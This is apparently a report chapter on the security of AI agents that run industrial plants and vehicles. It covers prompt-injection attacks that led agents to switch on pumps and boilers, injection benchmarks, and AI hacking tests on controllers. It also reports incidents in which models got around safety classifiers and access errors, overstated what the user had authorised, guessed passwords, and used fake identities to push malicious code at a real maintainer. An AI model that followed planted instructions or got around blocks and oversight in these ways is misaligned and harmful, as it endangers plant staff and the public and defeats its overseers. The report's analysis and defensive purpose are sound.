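In July 2025, the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet showed in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* how an agent could be misled into operating plant equipment. The blogger connected Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock plant through a free MCP server that links agents to a plant's supervisory software. In the scenario, an engineer uses the same agent for email and for the plant, and has told the program to accept all write requests because he is tired of confirming them. He asks for a summary of an email attachment, which contains hidden instructions. The agent wrote the summary and also switched on a pump in the mock plant.

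The MCP server had no bug. Veganmosfet recommends making agents read-only by default, requiring confirmation for every action and treating everything an agent reads as hostile. The damaged machines in the post are part of its story, and it reports only one success, with a model that is now old. The case still matches Hardy's. Connecting the agent to a pump made it dangerous, whereas it had been fairly harmless when it only summarised email.

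*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates attacks on a commercial product, Google's Gemini assistants, using real devices. The researchers acted as the users and sent themselves calendar invitations and emails containing instructions. When the user later asked about his schedule, the assistant read the invitation and followed the instructions in it, opening windows and turning on a boiler. Most of the 14 attacks demonstrated had no physical effects. The researchers rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. On their scale, turning on a boiler without the user's consent is moderate harm, while opening a window is severe because a burglar could climb in.

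Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and programs trained to detect injected instructions (classifiers). The researchers rated the remaining risk with such protections in place as very low to medium, using a scoring scheme rather than a count of failed attacks. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

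### How often injection works now

Models have become much harder to mislead since then. The easiest figures to compare come from a benchmark that Gray Swan, a security testing company, built from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, report that 464 participants in one of these contests made over 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and that no model was immune.

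The benchmark reuses about 1,800 attacks that had worked on several models. Its main figure is the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports 1.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same week, reports 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24 and 53 percent. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI tested with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left off its safeguards against injection.

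Fable 5.1 failed mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. When it worked through tools, as the tank's agent does, the attacks' success rate rounded to zero, which is encouraging for the waterworks. But the attacks in the benchmark aim at things like stealing data or moving money. A new setpoint looks more like ordinary work than a bank transfer does, so a model may be less likely to treat it as an attack.

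Anthropic warns that a fixed list of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports tests with attackers that adapt. In the coding and screen tests below, an automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The added protection consists of probes that inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. In the browser tests, it also includes a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

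| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded, no added protection | Attempts that succeeded, with protection | Scenarios broken at least once, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

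Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded, but the attacker still got through at least once in nine scenarios out of ten. Anthropic points out that real attackers have a harder job, because they don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts may give them away. But an outsider who regularly sends supplier documents to the waterworks also gets many attempts, and only one has to succeed.

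The absence of failures in the browser test is less conclusive than it looks, because the attacks were written for an older model and did not adapt to the protection. Even if one scenario in 37 were vulnerable, a sample of 110 would still show no failures about one time in 20.

When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a request that might involve hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the stronger coding test, all the successful attacks went through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The safeguard had therefore exposed the agent to these attacks. Requests about industrial controllers might well trigger the same switch, so an owner choosing an agent by its score should find out which model will answer.

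Nobody promises to reduce the rate to zero. In December 2025, OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

### Mistakes with no attacker

An agent can also flood the tank when no one has misled it. Suppose the register for the level target counts in tenths of a percent. An agent that writes 60, intending 60 percent, sets the target to 6 percent, and the controller's echo confirms that the write succeeded. If two tanks have similar names, the agent may lower the level in the wrong one. A level it read in the morning may still be in its context in the afternoon, with nothing to mark it as old.

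Retries are a subtler danger. If the controller's reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the command arrived and is likely to send it again. Repeating a command to set the target to 60 percent does no harm, but repeating a command to add chlorine doubles the dose. Tools for agents should therefore set absolute values where possible, and otherwise number each command so that the receiving program can discard repeats.

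Such a mistake could injure someone during maintenance. For example, a technician might stop a pump to clean it, and the agent might restart it because the level is falling. A note in the maintenance system protects the technician only if the agent reads and obeys it. A padlock that keeps the pump's breaker switched off works whatever the agent does, and technicians already use one to prevent human colleagues from making the same mistake.

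No one knows how often agents have made such mistakes on real equipment. Plant operators have blamed faulty parts or maintenance work for problems caused by attacks, and they could easily do the same with an agent's errors. The best measurements come from office software. OpenAI gave its models tasks in email, sales and project management programs, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended result, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

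OpenAI then gave the models written rules about when to stop and ask the user. The rules helped Sol, the weaker model, a lot, cutting its rate to 8.0 percent. Astra's rate fell less, to 3.0 percent, and most of its remaining mistakes were of a kind that the rules didn't prevent. Astra's rate is close to the one dangerous request in 30 that the float switch calculation assumed, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks and changing one tank's target is simple.

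### When something says no

A command checker, firewall or other safeguard will sometimes block a plant agent. OpenAI tested how its models Sol and Astra respond to being blocked. In one test, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by sending nearly the same command again, and Astra never did. In another test, the agent met an ordinary barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Although the stakes were low and OpenAI had switched off protections that might have stopped some of these attempts, an agent on a well-configured plant network would meet the same kind of access error.

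Such behaviour seems to be rare in actual use. Anthropic found its model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored inside the company. The workarounds served the user's task rather than any separate goal of the model's. If each request took a single output, ten thousand waterworks making one request a day each could together have up to one such case a day, though any one of them might never have one.

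Training can also teach bad habits by accident. Anthropic found that some of its training exercises had rewarded the model for guessing passwords, and that the model had started doing so in other exercises too. The company removed the faulty exercises from later training runs. An agent with that habit would often guess correctly on a network like those at the Polish wind farms, where many devices still had their factory passwords.

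The most serious known case of an agent taking harmful action that nobody requested comes from outside industry. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models on hacking exercises with a live internet connection and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison, there were 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the internet in 122 attempts at two exercises, and some were directed at real people and organisations. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that customers can't buy.

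In the worst instance, Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

A charitable explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. According to AISI's paper, as Willison quotes it, the institute was uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

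Confusion between test and reality does seem to have contributed to other incidents. Anthropic examined four others in which evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts found no other cases as severe. An engineer could make the same error by telling an agent it is working on a digital twin while its MCP server is connected to the real controller.

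These agents had instructions to break into something, unlike an agent that looks after a water tank, so the incidents are weak evidence about how often a plant agent would do harm. They are better evidence that a capable agent may use other people's systems to finish its task, and that good results on one test may not carry over to another. OpenAI's test offered a forbidden shortcut through the surrounding equipment during very hard hacking exercises. Sol attacked that equipment 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did. Yet Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* highlights independent tests, described in the same system card as OpenAI's test, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

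### Designing the agent so that text can't steer it

Probes and better training make a model less likely to follow planted text. An owner also has three main ways to set up the agent so that an attacker gains little if the model does follow it.

The owner can split the agent in two. One model reads the maintenance notes and emails but has no tools. It can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the inspection date and tank number. A fixed program checks that the date is valid and that the number belongs to a tank. A second model, which never receives the original text, combines the form with the operator's request and chooses the action. A planted note can then make the agent lower the tank level on the wrong day, but it can't make the agent start a pump, because the form has no field for that.

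The drawback is that any information without a field is lost. If someone writes in the note that the inlet valve has been sticking, that warning does not reach the second model. Adding a field for free-text remarks would fix this, but it would also bring back the original problem.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. For the tank, that is one write permission for one target, held by an agent that does nothing else. The MCP rules make this harder to maintain, because under them an agent that lacks a permission should request a broader one. If staff routinely grant those requests, the agent will end up with permission for everything it has ever tried to do.

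The program that runs the agent can also remove the write tools as soon as the agent opens anything from outside. The simulated block factory already hid tools according to the state of the machinery, and the same mechanism could hide them according to what the agent has read. The program has to do this because outside text can get a model to ignore an instruction not to write. The tools come back only in a fresh session that contains none of the outside text. In the mock plant, this would have kept the pump off, whatever the engineer had clicked earlier.

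At the waterworks, the operator would ask for a summary of the inspection notice in one session and for the new target in another, and would copy the number across himself, which takes perhaps a minute. Deciding what counts as outside text is harder. Emails obviously count, but so do suppliers' manuals, and perhaps comments that a contractor typed into the historian. If the owner counts all of these, the agent will hardly ever have its write tools, but if he counts only emails, somebody may mislead the agent through the other sources.

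None of this protects against a document that is wrong. An old manual may give a maximum level from before the tank got a new overflow pipe. The manual contains no injected instructions for a probe to find, it comes from a trusted source, and the split agent would copy its figure into the form.

### Which protections still work

A protection still works against a misled agent if nothing the agent reads can change the protection's decision. Authentication alone doesn't stop a misled agent, because a planted note changes what the agent requests but leaves its certificate valid. Giving the agent a narrow role still limits the damage. Firewalls and filters fail in the same way if a rule lets the agent write to the equipment, but a one-way gateway stops every command.

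A command checker passes the test as long as its rules and readings come from somewhere the agent can't write to. The float switch responds only to water, so it passes too. If the agent is kept out of active control, a planted note can affect the valve only by causing the agent to give advice that convinces the operator.

A misled agent can still send a harmful command that every rule allows, such as a target of 45 percent on the night of a large fire. The waterworks can narrow the permitted range until even the worst value in it would be acceptable on any night, or have the operator enter the number.

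## Does the difficulty of industrial equipment still protect it?

Besides misleading the waterworks' own agent, attackers can use agents of their own, which may help them work out how unfamiliar equipment is set up. Someone who breaks into the plant's network finds numbered registers without labels. He has to work out which protocol the controller uses, which register holds the tank's target level, and whether 60 means percent or centimetres. Owners have long relied on this difficulty for protection, which is called security through obscurity.

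The obscurity of industrial equipment never did much to prevent crude damage. The attackers who cut American water utilities off from their controllers in July 2026 didn't need to know anything about pumps or tanks. Obscurity helped more against attackers trying to hold a process in a dangerous state while the controller acts to correct it. Stuxnet did this at Natanz, but only after its developers had prepared extensively for that one target.

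*How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes several specialists who think AI is weakening this protection. One of them, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, says targeting a one-of-a-kind system takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". The specialists work for companies that sell security, and Wieczorek's estimate sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement. Several groups took measurements in 2026.

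### 240 attempts on four controllers

The most careful test is *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It connected four commercial controllers from different makers to four simulated processes: a water tank, a heated process, a vessel where both level and temperature matter, and a set of four linked tanks. Each of five language models attacked all 16 combinations three times, for 240 runs in total.

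Each agent started with a network connection to the controller, the controller's address, a description of the process, live readings and a harmful goal. It had to work out which protocol the controller used and what each stored value did. A run lasted at most 100 actions or one hour. A fixed program then scored the run from independent recordings, so an agent's own claim of success did not affect the score. The researchers had checked in advance that each process stayed out of danger when left alone and that the harmful state was reachable.

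| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 |
| Wrote to something that affected the process | 137 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most of the failures happened at one of two barriers. The first was the interface, which stopped 98 runs before the agent had a single valid reading. Agents got a reading in 118 of 120 runs on two of the controllers, one of which used Modbus, but in only 12 of 60 runs on each of the other two. Zhou and colleagues can't say how much of the difference comes from the protocol, because each controller also had its own connection requirements and supporting software.

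Agents that could read could nearly always write. The researchers had deliberately left their controllers writable, but a standard Modbus controller is no stricter.

The second barrier was the process itself. A write that the controller accepts does not necessarily cause a flood, because the controller keeps reading its sensors and correcting, and its program may also contain protective limits. In 62 runs, the agent changed something relevant but never held the harmful condition for the full 30 seconds. The single tank was the easiest target, with 25 successes in the 34 runs that reached a relevant write. The four linked tanks were the hardest, because the agent had to keep one tank nearly full and another about half full at the same time. Agents did this in 11 of 33 runs.

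The protective limits helped less than they could have because they reacted mainly to extremes. In the single tank, the harmful condition began at 85 percent but forced recovery began only at 90 percent, so between those points only the ordinary control loop counteracted the agent. In the vessel with two quantities, the recovery logic responded to a high level but left the heater unchanged. Zhou and colleagues recommend guarding the whole dangerous region, including dangerous combinations of values that are each acceptable alone. The float switch at the waterworks is correctly placed below the level at which harm begins.

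### The model an attacker would choose

Across five models, 31.3 percent of runs succeeded, but this average understates the danger because an attacker needs only the best model. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, or 79 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three attempts on only 9 of them.

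Zhou and colleagues regard the trouble with unfamiliar interfaces as friction, and tie the second barrier more closely to the behaviour of the process itself. Even so, GPT 5.5's results suggest that the second barrier won't outlast the first. GPT 5.5, the best model in the test, made a relevant write in 40 runs and sustained the harm in 38 of them, so eight of its ten failures happened at the interface. The physics of these four processes was hardly an obstacle for it. A real plant has far more interacting parts and should be harder, but PLCBench can't show by how much.

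GPT 5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's best model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two later models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent and 17 percent. Neither solved any in the top class, "Elite". These challenges don't involve running an industrial process, but a newer model could probably beat GPT 5.5's 79 percent.

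### What process data is worth to an attacker

The researchers then repeated 90 of the runs, giving agents more information about the process but not about the controller. The agents now also received intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent behaviour. They got through the interface exactly as often as before, but after a relevant write they sustained the harm in 57 of 89 runs (64.0 percent), up from 38 of 86 (44.2 percent). The controllers, processes and models were the same, so the extra information probably caused the increase.

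A plant with a one-way gateway sends readings out all day, and owners tend to think of them as harmless. The gateway still protects the controller from a thief who copies the historian in the DMZ, because the copy provides no way to write to the controller. The danger arises when an attacker can take the readings from the office side and also reach the controller by another route, such as a forgotten modem. Zhou and colleagues advise that access to detailed data should never automatically include permission to write. The result also strengthens the case for protecting the waterworks' copy of the historian.

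### Sixteen minutes to the control zone

PLCBench's agents began with a connection to the controller. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested whether models could get that connection by themselves. It built an isolated imitation of a factory in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm, and divided the network into zones as a working factory would. It told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no documents about the equipment.

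*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models met all eight goals. For the last goal, a model found the arm, took control of it and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone. The test rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action.

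The eight-out-of-eight result counts goals achieved, so it doesn't show how many attempts each one took. The factory had some defences, which makes this test more realistic than PLCBench in one respect. Firewalls, zones and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in another run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often found a way around these obstacles. One supervisory gateway had open connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so anyone who controlled the gateway could reach all of them at once.

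Pogorelec writes that the models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done more slowly. The result is therefore most alarming for plants that leave factory passwords in place, as the Polish wind farms did. It is weaker evidence about plants whose controllers authenticate commands with properly managed keys.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. ExecutiveBiz reports that the company has launched a product that lures attackers' AI away from real systems to decoys.

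### Eight and a half hours for one controller

In September 2026, Forescout, which sells network security, published a test in which AI did much worse. Its researchers already had a working attack on a software flaw in one controller, and they wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same maker. Claude was trying to run foreign code on the device, whereas the agents in the other tests sent commands that the controllers were designed to accept.

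Claude succeeded, but a researcher had to steer it away from dead ends, correct its false leads and supply analysis of the controller's software. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage, not counting the researcher's time. Daniel dos Santos, who heads Forescout's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how". When the team then asked Claude to extend the attack, Claude permanently destroyed the controller.

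Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working. This is good evidence that expertise still mattered for that kind of attack. With AI, the job cost nearly 180 times Wieczorek's three dollars.

Owners can draw only limited conclusions from Forescout's test. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were no longer Anthropic's best models by then. The difficulty was in getting foreign code to run, which an attacker doesn't need to do on a controller that obeys any well-formed command, such as the waterworks' Modbus controller. A saboteur might also be satisfied with destroying the controller, which counted as a failure only because Forescout wanted something subtler.

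### An intruder in Monterrey

One intrusion provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In January 2026, an intruder in the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the network. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes the attack as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, asked Dragos to help with the water utility, and Dragos reviewed more than 350 artifacts from the intrusion.

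Claude identified an industrial gateway and a management platform on the utility's network, and singled out the platform as a possible route to the control equipment. Investigators found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial equipment but can make it more visible to intruders who are already in the office network. Dragos had some commercial reason to make the incident sound worse. Its account suggests that AI first removes the obscurity of product names. An intruder who would have scrolled past an unfamiliar name now learns from AI that it belongs to a water system. The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers also describes attackers using AI in preparation.

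### Through the office network

Most intruders have to cross an ordinary company network before they reach industrial equipment, so tests of ordinary hacking matter here too. On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest such test yet. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company network, not a power plant. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

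AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and, unlike them, no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

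Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

AISI also has an industrial test network called Cooling Tower. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, although AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model soon solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 tries, so the April result could not have reassured plants for long.

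### How much of the protection is left

Much in these results supports the view that expertise still matters. Four of PLCBench's five models failed in about 80 percent of their runs, even with a working connection and a description of the process. Forescout's researchers could not leave Claude to do the job unsupervised. In Monterrey, the one case with a real intruder, nobody appears to have touched the control equipment. Attackers have also been doing damage without AI, so some may see no need for more sophisticated methods.

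Zhou and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their results, calling the remaining difficulty "eroding friction". The speed of change supports their view. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether that was a new trend or a single jump.

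Both readings are partly right, because the tests measured different kinds of difficulty. Running foreign code on an unfamiliar controller still required an expert in September 2026. But in most runs, GPT 5.5 needed no help to send ordinary commands to a controller on the same network and use them to keep a simple process in a bad state. The controllers in this report that obey any sender are exposed to this second kind of attack, so their owners should assume that obscurity now provides very little protection.

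Controllers stay in service for decades, so an owner who relies on their obscurity for protection is betting that no AI model released in that time will overcome it.

Obscurity also makes equipment harder to defend. Wieczorek gives the example of a system with only 12 copies in the world, too few for anyone to develop a security product for it. He expects AI agents to make such custom protection affordable. If he is right, AI agents could help protect unusual plants as well as expose them to attack. Forescout also recommends AI for tasks such as sorting security advisories, as long as people check its output.

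### Defences that these tests left out

None of this shows that an attack on a protected plant would succeed. PLCBench's agents started inside any firewall, so its results can't be used to judge a one-way gateway or a well-maintained network boundary. Nothing checked the agents' commands before they reached the controllers. Zhou and colleagues propose limiting the values that a session may write and rejecting changes that conflict with the state of the process, but they leave testing these defences to later work.

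The protective limits in PLCBench were part of the controllers' own programs. The agents could not have changed a limit enforced by a safety system on separate equipment or by a float switch that cuts the valve's power. The processes were also simulated, so nothing could break, and 30 seconds above a limit would not necessarily burst a real vessel.

AISI's result depends on the model running without OpenAI's usual safeguards. An attacker using the public version would run into them, but they only delay the threat. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. Nobody controls access to the downloadable models, so their safeguards are easy to bypass. AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will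 match the latest jump as quickly.

The largest gap is the absence of people who could intervene. PLCBench had no operators, and nobody was defending AISI's network. In 40 of the PLCBench runs, the agent disturbed the process for at least 5 seconds but never for the full 30, which suggests that an operator could have time to step in. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much time. At the waterworks, an operator would have had 160 seconds to step in before the tank with the stuck sensor passed its limit, but his screen would have shown a normal level throughout.

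## Do the same defences work on cars and robots?

Most industrial plants are fenced, and staff can usually shut the process down when something goes wrong. But a car is often parked in the street overnight, where anyone can touch it, and it can't simply stop on a motorway. A robot that works among people has the same problems, though it moves more slowly. Defences that suit a water tank may be weaker on these machines, and some could cause an accident.

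### How researchers took over cars

Any control unit on a car's CAN bus, the pair of wires the units share, can send any message. In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego reported in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* that an attacker who controls almost any one unit can bypass a wide range of the car's safety systems. In tests, they disabled the brakes and stopped the engine, regardless of what the driver did.

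The researchers had started with physical access to the car, which critics reasonably called unrealistic. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues therefore looked for ways in from outside, and they took control remotely, including over the car's built-in cellular connection.

The wider public heard about the problem in the summer of 2015, when the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

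Car owners can also add a remote connection themselves by plugging a small tracking device into the diagnostic port. Ian Foster, who wrote *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (2015) with Karl Koscher, had studied these devices and found that security "was often an afterthought". Such a device can expose a car much as the grid operator's modem exposed the smaller Polish heat plant.

### Keeping the radio away from the brakes

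Many carmakers now split the bus into segments and join them with a gateway, which forwards only messages on an approved list. The entertainment system and cellular modem might go on one segment, and the brakes and steering on another. If an intruder takes over the entertainment system and sends a brake command, the gateway should drop it. These segments do the same job as zones in a plant.

A gateway is also a simple way to keep a language model out of active control. Several carmakers have built voice assistants on such models. If the gateway passes only the assistant's requests to change the cabin temperature, a misled assistant can make the cabin uncomfortable but can't apply the brakes.

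A gateway between network segments is a weaker defence in a car because no fence keeps strangers away from the wiring. Some thieves reach the bus through the wiring behind a headlight, bypassing the cellular modem and the entertainment system. If the headlight shares a segment with the unit that unlocks the doors, a gateway elsewhere in the car can't block the thieves' messages to that unit.

Carmakers could divide the bus further, though this has drawbacks. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, describes two designs. One puts a guard device between each unit and the bus. The other uses relays to cut off the section of wiring that contains an attacker, along with any healthy units on it. Disconnecting a single unit can also be a mistake. If an intruder uses the brake computer to attack the entertainment system, switching off the brake computer would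 be far worse than the attack.

### Half of every message

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and their suppliers, publishes a method called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) for authenticating messages inside a car. The *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) has the sender attach a message authentication code, computed with a secret key, and part of a counter that prevents replays.

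The difficulty is space, because a classic CAN message holds at most 8 bytes (64 bits) of content. The specification includes two standard settings that divide this space differently.

| | General setting | Setting for CAN |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication code | 24 bits | 28 bits |
| Part of the counter sent | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Left for data in a 64-bit message | 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Chance that a blind guess passes | 1 in 16.8 million | 1 in 268 million |

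The code that proves who sent a message takes up half of the message, leaving 32 bits for data. If the data needs more space, the sender can put the code in a second message, which adds to the traffic on the bus.

Sending just part of the counter saves space and only slightly weakens the protection against replays, because both units keep the full counter and compute the code over all of it. The receiver fills in the missing bits from its own copy. With a simple counter and eight bits sent, this works as long as the receiver has missed fewer than 256 messages.

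Shortening the code does weaken it. AUTOSAR notes that codes of 64 bits and above generally count as sufficient against guessing, but a 64-bit code would leave no room for data. With 24 bits there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible codes. After *n* wrong guesses, the chance that one would have passed is about:

n / 16,777,216

A bus carries many messages, so the car needs to count failed checks and react before the count gets large. To keep an attacker's total chance of success below one in a million, the car would have to react after about 16 failures.

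SecOC's own attempt counter limits how many times a receiver rechecks one message before dropping it, but doesn't lock out a sender who keeps trying. The carmaker has to count failures across messages and decide what happens when the count reaches the limit. An office login can lock the account, but if a car's brakes stopped accepting messages after 16 failures, an attacker could disable them with 16 bad messages. Raising an alarm and changing the key seems safer, but the brakes have to keep working in the meantime.

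The specification also lets a carmaker configure a unit to accept messages that have failed the check. This may be useful during development, but the check provides no protection while the setting is on, as with the phased introduction CISA suggests for plants.

### What a shared key can't prove

The harder problem with SecOC is deciding which units hold which keys. Every unit on a CAN bus receives every message, so giving a group of units the same key is convenient, but an intruder who takes over one unit can then impersonate any other in the group. If each pair of units has its own key, the sender might have to transmit the same message several times with different codes. Serag and colleagues found few proposals that deal with this problem.

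One of the better defences for cars uses a central monitor that shares a different key with each unit, so a compromised radio can't forge the brake computer's authentication code. When the monitor detects a forged message, it interrupts the message during transmission, and the receivers discard it.

Even so, a compromised brake computer can send false brake readings with a valid code. To catch these, another unit would have to compare them with the wheel speeds, the pedal position and the car's actual deceleration. This is the same problem as the stuck sensor in the tank, although a car has more measurements to compare. Serag and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to model a whole vehicle well enough to do this, and suggest that it would be easier for something simple, such as an elevator.

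Authentication also doesn't stop an attacker from blocking other units' messages, because that doesn't require a valid code. In a car, a brake message that never arrives can do as much harm as a false one. Yet of the 107 papers in the review that contribute defences, only 5 mainly protect the bus's ability to carry messages, while 88 mainly protect messages against forgery and alteration.

Serag and colleagues examined three possible replacements for CAN and concluded that most of its problems would probably carry over, because all three still have many units sharing one channel. CANsec, a security layer for the newest version of CAN, is still in development. In a formal analysis of the draft, it protected against outsiders but not against a compromised unit that has the key. Serag and colleagues also imagined an ideal bus with perfect separation between units, and found that 6 of the 14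 types of attack they compared would still work on it. They infer all this from the standards and haven't tested the attacks on the newer buses. Even so, their findings are a good reason for carmakers to fix the key problem before spending money on a new bus.

### The rules for new cars

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, carmakers must manage cybersecurity to get approval to sell a vehicle type. They must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them, test the protection, watch for attacks after the sale, and report to the authorities at least once a year. Approval authorities also test a sample vehicle. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency. For models built in small numbers, the dates are July 2024 for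 new approvals and July 2026 for existing ones.

Carmakers mostly do this work by following ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for identifying threats, rating them, choosing protections and keeping them up to date over the vehicle's life. The agency says the regulation closely matches the standard. Both cover how a company manages risk, so neither requires a particular design such as SecOC.

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives" when the threat is a forged message from outside, such as one that imitates another vehicle. For malicious messages on internal networks such as CAN, measures to detect them only "should be considered". A carmaker whose risk assessment finds a serious danger on the internal bus must still address it, but the regulation seems to let the carmaker choose detection over authentication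 there, and perhaps justify doing neither.

China's mandatory standard, *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is more specific about commands from outside the car. The car must verify that a remote-control command is genuine and that its sender has permission. Testers forge commands and check whether the car carries them out. The car must also keep a record of each remote command, including who sent it, for at least six months.

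### Thieves test the bus

Car thefts show that carmakers have adopted these protections unevenly. In the best-known case, someone stole a Toyota RAV4 from Ian Tabor, a cybersecurity researcher. According to *Thieves Going Through Headlights to Steal Cars*, Tabor found that criminals could buy a car-theft device hidden in a Bluetooth speaker case. Ken Tindell, an engineer who analysed the theft, recommended that carmakers require cryptographic proof that messages between control units are genuine.

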